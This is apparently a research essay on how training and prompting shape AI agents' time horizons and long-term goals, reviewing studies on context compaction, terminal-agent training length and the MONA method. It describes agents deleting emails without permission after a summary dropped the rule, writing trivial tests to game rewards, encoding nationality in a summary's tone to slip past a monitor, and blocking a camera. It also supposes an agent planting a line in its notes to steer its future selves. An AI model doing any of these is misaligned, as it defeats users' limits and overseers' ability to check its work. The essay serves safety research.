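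In another test, the system prompt itself changed after 15 quarters, from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode consistently kept pursuing profits. Replacing the instruction may therefore not remove a goal while the context still contains a record of an agent pursuing it. A subagent that starts with an empty context has no such record to copy.

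### What the next prompt leaves out

A project often affects a subtask by restricting how it can be done. The agent with the online shop might know that it must not take the site down in December. If a summary mentions the login repair but omits that rule, the next session has only the goal of finishing the repair.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that had to suggest which emails a user should delete, but delete none until the user agreed. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. When the researchers sent a message such as "continue" after compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30. The compaction summary omitted the restriction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of those 30. When the researchers repeated the restriction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

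Across a wider set of tests, the programs that wrote the summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions on average. A separate program that collected the restrictions and added them to the summary kept more than 90%. Developers can therefore largely decide which of the project's requirements reach the next session.

Summaries preserve the task much better than they preserve instructions about how to do it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from scratch, the first summary omitted an average of about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted about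 two. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have no source to restore it from. The prompt for these summaries included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules made agents start to cheat, since the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, but not necessarily what it needs to continue correctly. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,100 agent runs and found that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgotten constraints, became the dominant problems as tasks grew longer.

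A time horizon that comes from the prompt lasts only as long as later prompts or summaries include it. A developer who wants a subagent to ignore the project can start it in an empty context and not mention the project. This doesn't remove a horizon learned in training, because the model's weights are the same in every session. A subagent trained to care about the larger question behind its assignment could bring that concern to assignments that aren't part of any larger question.

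Behavior learned in training can still depend on the text in the prompt. Mosaic's subagents read the same opening lines in every training run, so the model could learn to work for a main agent only when those lines appear. Researchers could check by asking the model who built a bridge without mentioning a main agent, much as they could test the shopkeeping agent on someone else's code. *Mosaic* doesn't test its multi-session models on a single session. The trading experiments don't answer the question either, because they cover only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge.

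## Terminal agents trained on longer runs

A prompt that describes the project can lengthen an agent's horizon. Training on long runs might do the same, even if no prompt mentions a project. An agent trained on tasks that take hours could have a weaker sense of when it is finished, and keep working after it fixes the login bug.

### Month-long episodes

Carlsmith thinks neither five-minute nor month-long training directly pushes a model to care about what happens after the episode, but that such a goal becomes "at least somewhat" more likely as episodes get longer. His main reason is that a goal about the distant future might require a whole collection of habits, beliefs and patterns of attention, and a model trained on month-long work would already have many of them, such as practice in reasoning about distant consequences. Episode length would matter little if a model instead consisted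 of a general-purpose planner with a separate goal plugged into it, because training could then swap in a different goal.

Carlsmith is unsure about much of this. He calls it especially speculative that long episodes would make a model think more about what comes after them, and so give it later outcomes to form goals about. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a month-long time horizon might extend into the indefinite future. He considers whether simplicity could justify this intuition, but it isn't clear to him that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". He leaves out the argument that longer episodes make models more goal-directed and more aware of their situation, because he is only discussing models that already have both traits.

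Longer episodes can matter even if the model's goals don't extend beyond them. In a month-long episode, a model that seeks only reward would have a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt could increase its reward before the month ended. Few such attempts could do so within a five-minute episode.

An agent's goals are hard to observe, but it is easy to see when the agent stops. If training on longer work weakens an agent's sense that it has finished, agents trained this way should take longer to stop after solving a task.

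### Example runs cut at four lengths

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. They started with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 59,400 completed runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained the agent by imitation learning, which uses no reward and makes the agent more likely to do what the stronger model did at each point in an example run.

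Dang and colleagues trained four versions of the agent on the same runs, cutting each run off after 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens (4K, 8K, 12K and 16K). A cut removes the end of a long run, including the stronger model's decision to stop. Judging by how many runs qualified for a later experiment, about two thirds were longer than 8K tokens, so the 8K agent's training data included the endings of only the shorter jobs. The 16K agent's data also included more of what happens late in a run, such as failed commands and second attempts at a diagnosis.

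Each agent then had eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench v1.0, an earlier version of the benchmark used for CompactionRL:

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least 6 of 8 attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Going from 12K to 16K took 43% more training time and produced no more successes overall. But the results for single tasks changed a good deal. The 16K agent did better than the 12K agent on 11 tasks and worse on 13, gaining 18 successes and losing 19. The next table shows four tasks, with the number of successes out of eight and the average number of turns per run in brackets. (A turn is one round of acting and reading the result.)

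| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair an old Fortran build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
| Crack the password of an archive | 0 | 0 | 4 (27.1) | 5 (32.6) |
| Write a simple web scraper | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Use the text editor Vim | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

The 16K agent was better at recovering from problems. The Fortran build has to fail before an agent can repair it, and the 16K agent repaired it in seven of eight attempts, taking fewer turns than the 8K agent. On the web scraper, the 4K agent never recovered after seeing the bug. For example, it dismissed the faulty output as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the corrupted data file. Four of the 16K agent's five successes on that task were recoveries, one after 22 turns.

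Dang and colleagues see the same persistence as harmful on tasks the 8K agent could already solve. On the Vim task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13.0 turns per run, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23.1. In its failed attempts at the web scraper task, the 16K agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and either corrected it over and over or broke the script.

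The figures for single tasks are weak evidence. Dang and colleagues treat differences of one or two successes as noise. If two agents each had a 50% chance of succeeding, their scores over eight attempts would differ by two or more about 45% of the time. The 4K agent also took more turns with Vim than the 16K agent, so longer training examples didn't always lead to longer runs. The 12K agent did worst of the three longer-trained agents on the web scraper, although it took no more turns than the 8K agent, so running too long can't explain its failures.

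The results across all tasks are more convincing. The 16K agent had 21 successful runs of 20 turns or more, compared with 11 for the 8K agent. Its successful runs averaged 12.7 turns, compared with 10.8 for the 12K agent. Some of that increase comes from solving tasks that need many turns, such as a maze that only the 16K agent could solve.

Turn counts are easier to compare on a task that several agents always solve. Dang and colleagues also trained an agent in two stages, first on all runs cut at 8K and then on half of the longer runs cut at 16K, choosing the runs whose later parts the first-stage agent assigned the highest probability. Both this agent and the ordinary 16K agent fixed a broken Python package in all eight attempts, but the two-stage agent took 9.9 turns on average and the ordinary agent took 17.5. So training on long examples doesn't always make an agent slow to finish.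 The reason for the difference is less clear, because two-stage training produced almost the same number of successes overall with all the longer runs (123) as with the chosen half (122). With Vim, the agent trained on the chosen half failed all eight attempts.

This experiment bears on only part of Carlsmith's argument. He is concerned with updates that depend on the consequences of an action, and imitation learning has no such updates. The agent may have picked up a habit of working longer because the stronger model worked longer at the same stage. Dang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why success levels off with longer examples, but they say it doesn't explain the over-persistence, which they report as an empirical finding.

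### Short puzzles and long ones

Longer tasks are usually harder. To separate length from difficulty, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that need the same rules and the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for example, a board with more empty cells takes more moves. They also used the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Their study, *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, was accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's entry on the study, *horizon length*.

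Longer tasks alone destabilized reinforcement learning. With more steps, the agent has more chances to make a mistake, and it is harder to tell which steps led to the reward. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Sudokus with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. Reinforcement learning kept up with another method on the shorter puzzles but fell 12.5 percentage points behind on the longest. That method makes random changes to the whole model and keeps more of those that lead to higher scores, so it doesn't have to divide a reward among moves.

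Kim and colleagues made training more stable by reducing the number of decisions. They let the agent take several actions in one turn, such as filling several cells at once, or broke the puzzle into subgoals. Agents trained on these shorter horizons generalized better to longer versions of the same task. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a model trained on boards with 20 to 30 empty cells that could still solve boards with 45. That model might not solve a board that required an unfamiliar technique.

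WisPaper attributes this to greater accuracy at each step. An agent with a 95% chance of filling each cell correctly has a 36% chance of completing 20 cells without error and a 10% chance of completing 45. At 99% per cell, the chances are 82% and 64%. An agent that learns to be accurate on short boards will therefore do much better on long ones, whatever its goals.

The agent had apparently learned to fill the board, however many cells that took. If it had learned to stop after about 30 moves, like Carlsmith's agent that learned a limit in clicks, it would have left the larger boards unfinished. So a completion goal learned on short tasks can keep an agent working through a much longer one. But a full Sudoku board is a clear end point, and these results don't show whether the agent would look for more to do afterwards.

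Other tasks transfer less well. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained the same small model by imitation on four-step workflows. It learned to complete all of them, but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and no sixteen-step ones. Even when given correct earlier steps, it chose the right action only 68.8% of the time after the fourth step of an eight-step workflow. At that rate, it would get four steps in a row right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, likewise found that models asked for the shortest path consistently failed when the problems grew longer. Reinforcement learning made their training more stable but did not raise the limit on what they could solve. The later steps of a workflow may require something the shorter workflows didn't teach, whereas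 late moves in a Sudoku are much like early ones.

### Habit, doubt or a wider goal

The 16K agent that kept polishing a working web scraper may simply have learned to keep going. It may also have been uncertain whether the script was correct, or had a goal that a finished script only partly achieved. Neither Dang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these explanations, but other work makes some of them more plausible.

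The best evidence for doubt comes from Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*. They saved the state of the code after every step of a coding agent's run and later checked each version against the benchmark's tests, which the agent never saw. This showed when the agent had first solved the task and how long it then went on. The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified:

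| Model | Steps to first correct version | Steps after it | Share of the run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Across the settings analyzed, agents spent 48–63% of these extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15–29% on exploring the code. Most agents rarely edited the code again. An agent pursuing a goal larger than the task might be expected to spend more of its extra time making improvements.

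Such checking is reasonable for an agent that can't see the tests. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the tasks, and in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, its first edit was already correct. Its first edit was therefore correct in only about 36% of all attempts, so an agent that always stopped there would usually submit a wrong answer. But continuing is also risky, because in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and failed the task.

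Some agents persist even when they know they are stuck, which doubt can't explain. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles that only a person could remove, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to recognize the obstacle, on average within about eight steps. A third of the runs still continued to the 80-step limit.

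Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions for when to use it. The share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, although one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. The goal of completing the task is enough to explain this behavior. An agent with that goal has no natural place to stop if it can't finish, and the tool gave it an acceptable way to end the run. An agent can therefore be very persistent without caring about anything beyond its task.

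Training can also reward persistence directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a training method for search agents, gives a limited bonus for tool calls in runs that earn some reward for their answer, to encourage exploration. Mosaic's rule instead favors successful runs with fewer sessions. An agent trained with a bonus like *LexiHorizon*'s might make extra searches on an easy question even with no uncertainty about the answer.

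Training on longer runs may also make an agent pay less attention to its goal. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained simulated robots on recorded movements, treating a later state in each recording as the goal the robot had been trying to reach. The further away that state is, the less it usually helps predict the next action. For example, three objects can be put in place in six different orders, so the final arrangement doesn't determine which one to pick up first. Robots trained on distant goals responded less to their goal and more to their current situation, even when given a nearby goal. This hurt performance more in robots trained by imitation than in those trained by reinforcement learning.

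Something similar could have happened to the 16K agent, which also learned by imitation. If it reacted mainly to the latest output on its screen, a small formatting problem could keep it busy, whatever the user had asked for. The parallel is loose, because Dang and colleagues' agents had the same instructions at every training length and only the amount of later work changed. But if this explanation is right, long training weakens the original goal without replacing it with a wider one.

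### An experiment to tell them apart

One could separate habit, doubt and a wider goal by removing the doubt and then giving the agent something useful to do for a later session. Researchers would train one agent on short tasks and another on long ones, using reinforcement learning on the final outcome and the same total amount of training. Both agents would then get the same short job, such as fixing the shop's login bug, with one of four endings:

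- Nobody tells the agent whether its fix is correct.
- The system runs the complete set of tests, reports that the fix has passed, locks the code, and states that nothing further will affect the result.
- The system does the same, and the agent also finds a folder of notes that later sessions on the shop will read.
- The folder is there, but the system deletes it when the session ends.

In each case, the agent decides when to stop. The three explanations predict different behavior:

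| What keeps the agent going | No confirmation | Confirmed and locked | Notes reach later sessions | Notes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the fix | Keeps checking | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Habit of carrying on | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| Wider goal | May keep checking | Stops | Writes useful notes | Stops |

The comparison between the last two endings matters most. If an agent with training like CompactionRL's writes notes only out of habit, it should write them just as carefully when the system is about to delete them. A difference between the two endings would suggest that the agent cares whether anyone benefits from the notes. That difference would bear on Carlsmith's argument only if it were larger in the agent trained on long tasks. If both agents showed it equally, it could come from the original model or from the mention of later sessions.

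An agent might also write notes because it takes a notes folder as a request to fill it. Researchers could test for this by penalizing note-writing, for example by taking a little off the agent's score for each extra turn. Writing notes would then be like giving in Krueger and colleagues' game. Researchers could also vary who reads the notes. An agent that gives up score to help the next session on the same shop may have a goal that extends to the whole project. If it also gives up score to help after the shop's project has ended, its goal extends further.

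The experiment would need about 60 attempts per agent, rather than eight, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference were as large as the one with Vim (5 successes in 8 against 3 in 8). Researchers would also need to train each agent several times from different random starting points, since two training runs on identical data can produce agents that stop at different times. Dang and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeating the evaluation, which doesn't measure that variation.

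## Short episodes graded for their long-term value

Developers can train a terminal agent on runs that take hours, but they can't train an agent on thousands of year-long attempts at running a shop. Even if a simulator made the year pass quickly, a single reward at the end would teach the agent very little. *h1* (2025), on training models to reason through longer and longer tasks, explains that very few early attempts at a long task earn any reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

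Instead, developers can have the agent work for an hour or a day and grade the result by what they expect it to lead to. The episode is short, but the grade covers effects as far ahead as the grader considers. Chatbot training already uses stand-ins for later results. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, points out that effects on well-being come late and are hard to observe. Developers therefore reward what they can see immediately, such as engagement or how helpful a reply seems. Rewarding each reply separately favors agreeing with the user and keeping the conversation going, even when the user would do better to stop.

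### A year of company profit

Carlsmith imagines a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the next year. The company doesn't have time to let the model act, wait a year, reward it and repeat. But it can reward short-term work that seems likely to raise profit in the long run. The model may then learn to aim for good assessments, whether or not they lead to profit. Or it may come to care about next year's profit itself. That would be a beyond-episode goal, because no training update depends on next year's profit, and the company would have created it on purpose.

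Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model learns a goal other than the one its reward specifies, and they usually treat it as a failure. Carlsmith notes that the company would be trying to cause it. The company would reward the model only for a good assessment today, hoping that the model ends up wanting something else.

Which goal the model learns depends partly on the grader. Carlsmith compares the model to an employee whose supervisor is hard to manipulate and good at judging which work will be profitable. An employee who works for long-term profit will do at least as well in performance reviews as one who studies the supervisor, and won't spend time thinking about the supervisor. If the supervisor is careless, studying them can lead to better reviews. For example, if the person who grades the shop agent reads its daily reports but never looks at the shop, an agent that writes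 impressive reports will score higher than one that quietly renews the security certificate.

The company's reward can cover effects as far ahead as the grader forecasts, whereas in month-long training the length of the episode sets the limit. If someone grades an hour's work by its predicted effect on the shop in ten years, the reward favors thinking ten years ahead.

Forecasts are also vaguer than results, and Carlsmith thinks this makes a harmful long-term goal harder to rule out. A grader may be able to tell that a model's work will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of damage to other people. Suppose two versions of the shop agent each propose a subscription service. One wants the shop to do well by treating customers fairly. The other wants profit by any means and has made the subscription very hard to cancel. If the grader expects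 the same income from both and overlooks the cancellation page, both versions get the same reward, and training doesn't favor the first. A reward based on actual results after three years could favor it, provided the reward counted the harm to customers.

The same problem affects goals meant to keep a model safe. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who want a model to have a long-term goal limited by honesty and count on the honesty to prevent scheming. They may not be able to tell whether the model learned the honesty limit.

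Developers might avoid this kind of training. Carlsmith suggests that the best way to get a model to work towards a year's profit may be to build an agent from trained parts and have the user set the goal, without training the agent much on whether it achieves such goals. The long horizon would then come from the prompt.

### Grades that change later

Developers can revise an episode's grade after first assigning it. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, with human feedback on a wide variety of tasks. In the discussion of that essay, Cotra argued that Magma would probably revise rewards long after giving them, and not only to punish bad behavior it discovered late. Magma would immediately give Alex its best guess at the right reward, so that training didn't have to wait, and would correct that reward as more information came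 in. The corrected rewards would make Alex better at long-range planning, which Magma wants.

Suppose Alex fixes the shop's login page during an hour-long episode in March, and the grader gives the episode a reward of 0.8. In June, the shop discovers that the fix locked out every customer with an old password. Magma lowers the reward to 0.2 and trains on the episode again. That update depends on an event three months after Alex finished. In Carlsmith's terms, the intuitive episode lasts an hour, but the incentivized episode lasts at least three months. Someone who looked only at the length of the training runs would greatly underestimate the horizon of the reward.

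Revising rewards later replaces forecasts with facts, so it should help with the vagueness that worries Carlsmith. But it also lets training reinforce actions that influence those facts. If Magma revises its rewards according to customer complaints, training could favor a login fix that also makes the complaint form harder to find.

### Whether long-term goals need to be trained

Carlsmith thinks that long episodes and far-sighted grading both make scheming more likely, so he asks whether developers need to train models to pursue long-term goals. They will certainly be tempted to, because people want AI to work towards things like a profitable year. Ordinary safety training also pushes models towards long-term goals. Developers may use short conversations to train a chatbot to be harmless, but they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, and to avoid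 poisoning the next century's drinking water, whatever short task it is working on.

Carlsmith still thinks a lot of valuable work needs no long-term goal. He is mainly interested in AI safety research. A model can write a paper, run a short experiment, look for bugs or test a system's security, and people can grade each piece of work soon afterwards with the help of other AI. People can also consider the long-term effects themselves before they use the work.

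He extends this to a year-long task that the person setting it couldn't do themselves. Someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan, then further steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward for its latest proposal and isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If the person can recognize a good next step without being able to think of it, the AI's best way to get its reward is to propose steps that lead to the billion. Carlsmith suggests thinking of this AI as a succession of agents that each look only a very short way ahead.

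This works only if the person can check the steps. Otherwise, the AI may persuade its supervisor to approve plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith distinguishes this failure from a plan optimized to take power. He also accepts several other objections. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not control a model's goals well enough to keep them short-term. A short-sighted but powerful AI may be easy to turn into a long-term optimizer, a worry he thinks is correct. Training a model directly on long-term goals may also work better.

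### Approval for one step at a time

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. The multi-step kind takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

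Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent, at each step *i*, towards the action with the highest expected value of

r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

MONA removes everything after the first term and adds an approval, *a_i*:

r_i + a_i

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train a language model this way, the program collects a normal run, cuts it into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and makes a standard policy-gradient update.

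The approval is much like an exit value in Dietterich's maze, except that the agent gets one after every move. When the robot is 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper, a move towards the upper door leaves 4 moves to the door and 2 more to the goal, or 6 in total. A move towards the lower door leaves 2 + 6 = 8. An overseer who knows the maze gives these moves approvals of −6 and −8. Adding −1 for the move itself gives −7 and −9, so a robot that looks only one move ahead heads for the upper door, which is the better choice. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task. If the approval reflects how well a fallible expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

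In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways an agent can come to take the future into account, of which MONA allows only the first. In the first, the person who gives the reward thinks ahead and gives more reward to actions that seem useful later. In the second, the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so the agent learns whatever happened to earn reward, including strategies that nobody understands.

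Farquhar and colleagues also analyze the agent's incentives with a diagram of what influences what. In ordinary training, arrows lead from each action through all later states to all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. In MONA, the arrows from an action reach only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer now but none to set up something that will earn approval later.

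### Easy tests

The first experiment resembles a project in which a developer relies on the agent to define success. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. In the second step, the agent wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were trivial to pass.

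Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did exactly that. For a problem about removing repeated items from a list, one wrote the same test over and over, in which an empty list should stay empty. It then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The table uses the paper's weights, which count the tests a tenth as much as the code, with invented results and slightly simplified scoring:

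| | Ten easy tests | Ten varied tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward for the code | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Total that ordinary training credits to the tests | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Total that MONA credits to the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, the easy tests are paired with a program of about 35 characters that passes all of them, and the varied tests with a 200-character program that passes nine out of ten. Ordinary training strongly favors the easy tests, while MONA favors neither.

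Over ten training runs per method, the agents trained with MONA earned less reward, but their programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests that neither kind of agent saw. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods, which differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted as reward for writing the tests.

In the last row of the table, easy tests score as well as varied ones, so Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the method's inventors, in an interview why the MONA agents didn't write easy tests too. Lindner thinks the main reason is that the model scoring the tests didn't judge correctness alone, and gave slightly higher scores to more thorough tests. He considers this a fair imitation of a human reviewer, who might miss the trick but would find ten identical tests odd. The team never ran a version that rewarded only correctness. MONA removed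 a strong incentive to write easy tests, and what the agents wrote instead depended on the slight preference in the grading or on the model's original habits.

### Loans and a hidden nationality

In the second experiment, the same model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted an agent that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. Each right decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used nationality could reach 1.

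Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above 0.4, although the monitor hardly ever caught them mentioning nationality. They had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earns $61,468 and spends $61,113, and the summary says this gives her a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Such changes made the agents' decisions much worse, which confirms that they had been using nationality.

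The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to them. Training never rewarded their summaries for being useful in the second step, so Filan asked how they decided so well. Lindner answered that an application contains only five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat them all. In a long project, where a session has to choose what to pass on, the agent would depend more on the approval to learn which information to include.

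*MONA* presents the experiment as a case of an agent learning to evade a monitor, but a mistake later cast doubt on the monitor's role. *MONA three month later*, an update from the same team, reports that they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward in one run, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same. The team suspects that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly, and that hiding it was the easier strategy to learn. The hiding is therefore explained by the reward for the later decision, not by the penalty for mentioning nationality. MONA stops the later decision's reward from reaching the summary.

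### A blocked camera

The third experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each move deducted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. But the agent could first block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole. If pushing in one box takes 10 moves, the intended solution earns 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 25 moves earns 1.75.

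This world is small enough for the researchers to calculate the best behavior for an agent looking any number of moves ahead. They based the approval on how good each position was for an agent that pushed in exactly one box. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one move ahead did what they wanted, and agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good results without hacking. Without approval, a short-sighted agent couldn't do the task. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe because the hack took longer.

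Farquhar and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from their published data:

| | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath) | 0% | 11.9% |

One of the three original runs with ordinary training never learned to hack. The last row comes from Heath's own experiment. Ideal approval requires someone who already knows how to do the task, so Heath replaced it with two simple learned models. One predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behavior, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to blocking the camera. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera but rarely completed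 the task.

Heath trained these agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agents competent, or it might bring the hacking back.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might want to see what an action leads to before approving it, in order to grade it accurately, but this can undo the benefit of MONA. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to the tone without detecting it.

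Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. For the shop agent's login fix, the safest option they describe is for the overseer to ask whether the fix would help if the overseer had to finish the job. A less restrictive option is for the overseer to predict how useful the fix will be if the agent carries on. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might correctly predict a high score without considering how the agent would get it. Simulating the result is riskier still, and using the actual result makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Cotra's late revision would fall at that end of the ranking, because Magma changes the reward after seeing what happened. Mosaic's session signal, computed from how much a session improved the model's chance of giving the right answer, would be hard to use in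 MONA for much the same reason.

### What the short horizon costs

MONA agents usually earn less of the measured reward because they aren't trained to maximize its total. This was good in the first two experiments, where the measured reward was wrong, but it is a real loss when the reward is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who only later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer might well not have approved it.

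Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less damaging than it looked. The commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and seemed to understand much of its purpose once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur opponent to see how far it could surpass that opponent. Lindner liked the idea and compared it to supervising research, where he often recognizes excellent proposals that he couldn't have come up with himself.

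The downside also depends on how large a step is. Lindner described an agent that would normally work for a day before anyone graded the result. With MONA, it might work for an hour before the overseer judged whether its approach was good. He would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up something that people couldn't undo. A step can be a whole unit of a project, such as the login repair, with its own actions and its own opportunities for cheating. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. Some agents in the programming experiment wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the length penalty was partly meant to stop this.

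Lengthening the step or the horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91 because it pursues a reward that leads to a bad outcome.

They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacking they expect people can notice and correct. Lindner said in 2025 that the team hadn't managed to produce the realistic demonstrations they had hoped for, and that their coding experiment isn't how anyone would really train a coding agent. He noted that ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate single responses, is already close to MONA.

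### One reward, two intentions

Carlsmith's company and a developer using MONA could give an agent exactly the same reward after an hour of work, based on the long-term value that a grader expects from that work. The company might want the agent to end up caring about that value, while the developer wants an agent that follows plans the overseer understands and has no reason to make other plans. The reward alone doesn't determine which of these agents training will produce.

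The argument about incentives doesn't determine the time horizon of the agent's own goals either. Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent doesn't "care" about the returns from a future action, but their proof concerns the quantity that training maximizes. It would apply to the agent's goals only if the agent wanted exactly what training rewarded, and they warn in their blog post that the two may differ. *MONA three month later* notes that the method doesn't address goal misgeneralization directly, though it may help by making hidden reasoning less likely. Lindner agreed with Filan that the work is mostly about bad behavior that training rewards, rather than bad behavior that comes from what the model was already inclined to want.

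An agent with a longer-term goal could also use a single step to influence later ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention that an agent might reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its future selves to a course it prefers. The shop agent could do this with a line in its notes, such as an instruction to keep customer data on a server that only the agent uses. If the overseer sees nothing odd in the line, they won't penalize it, and the agent may follow it in later steps because it reads the same notes.

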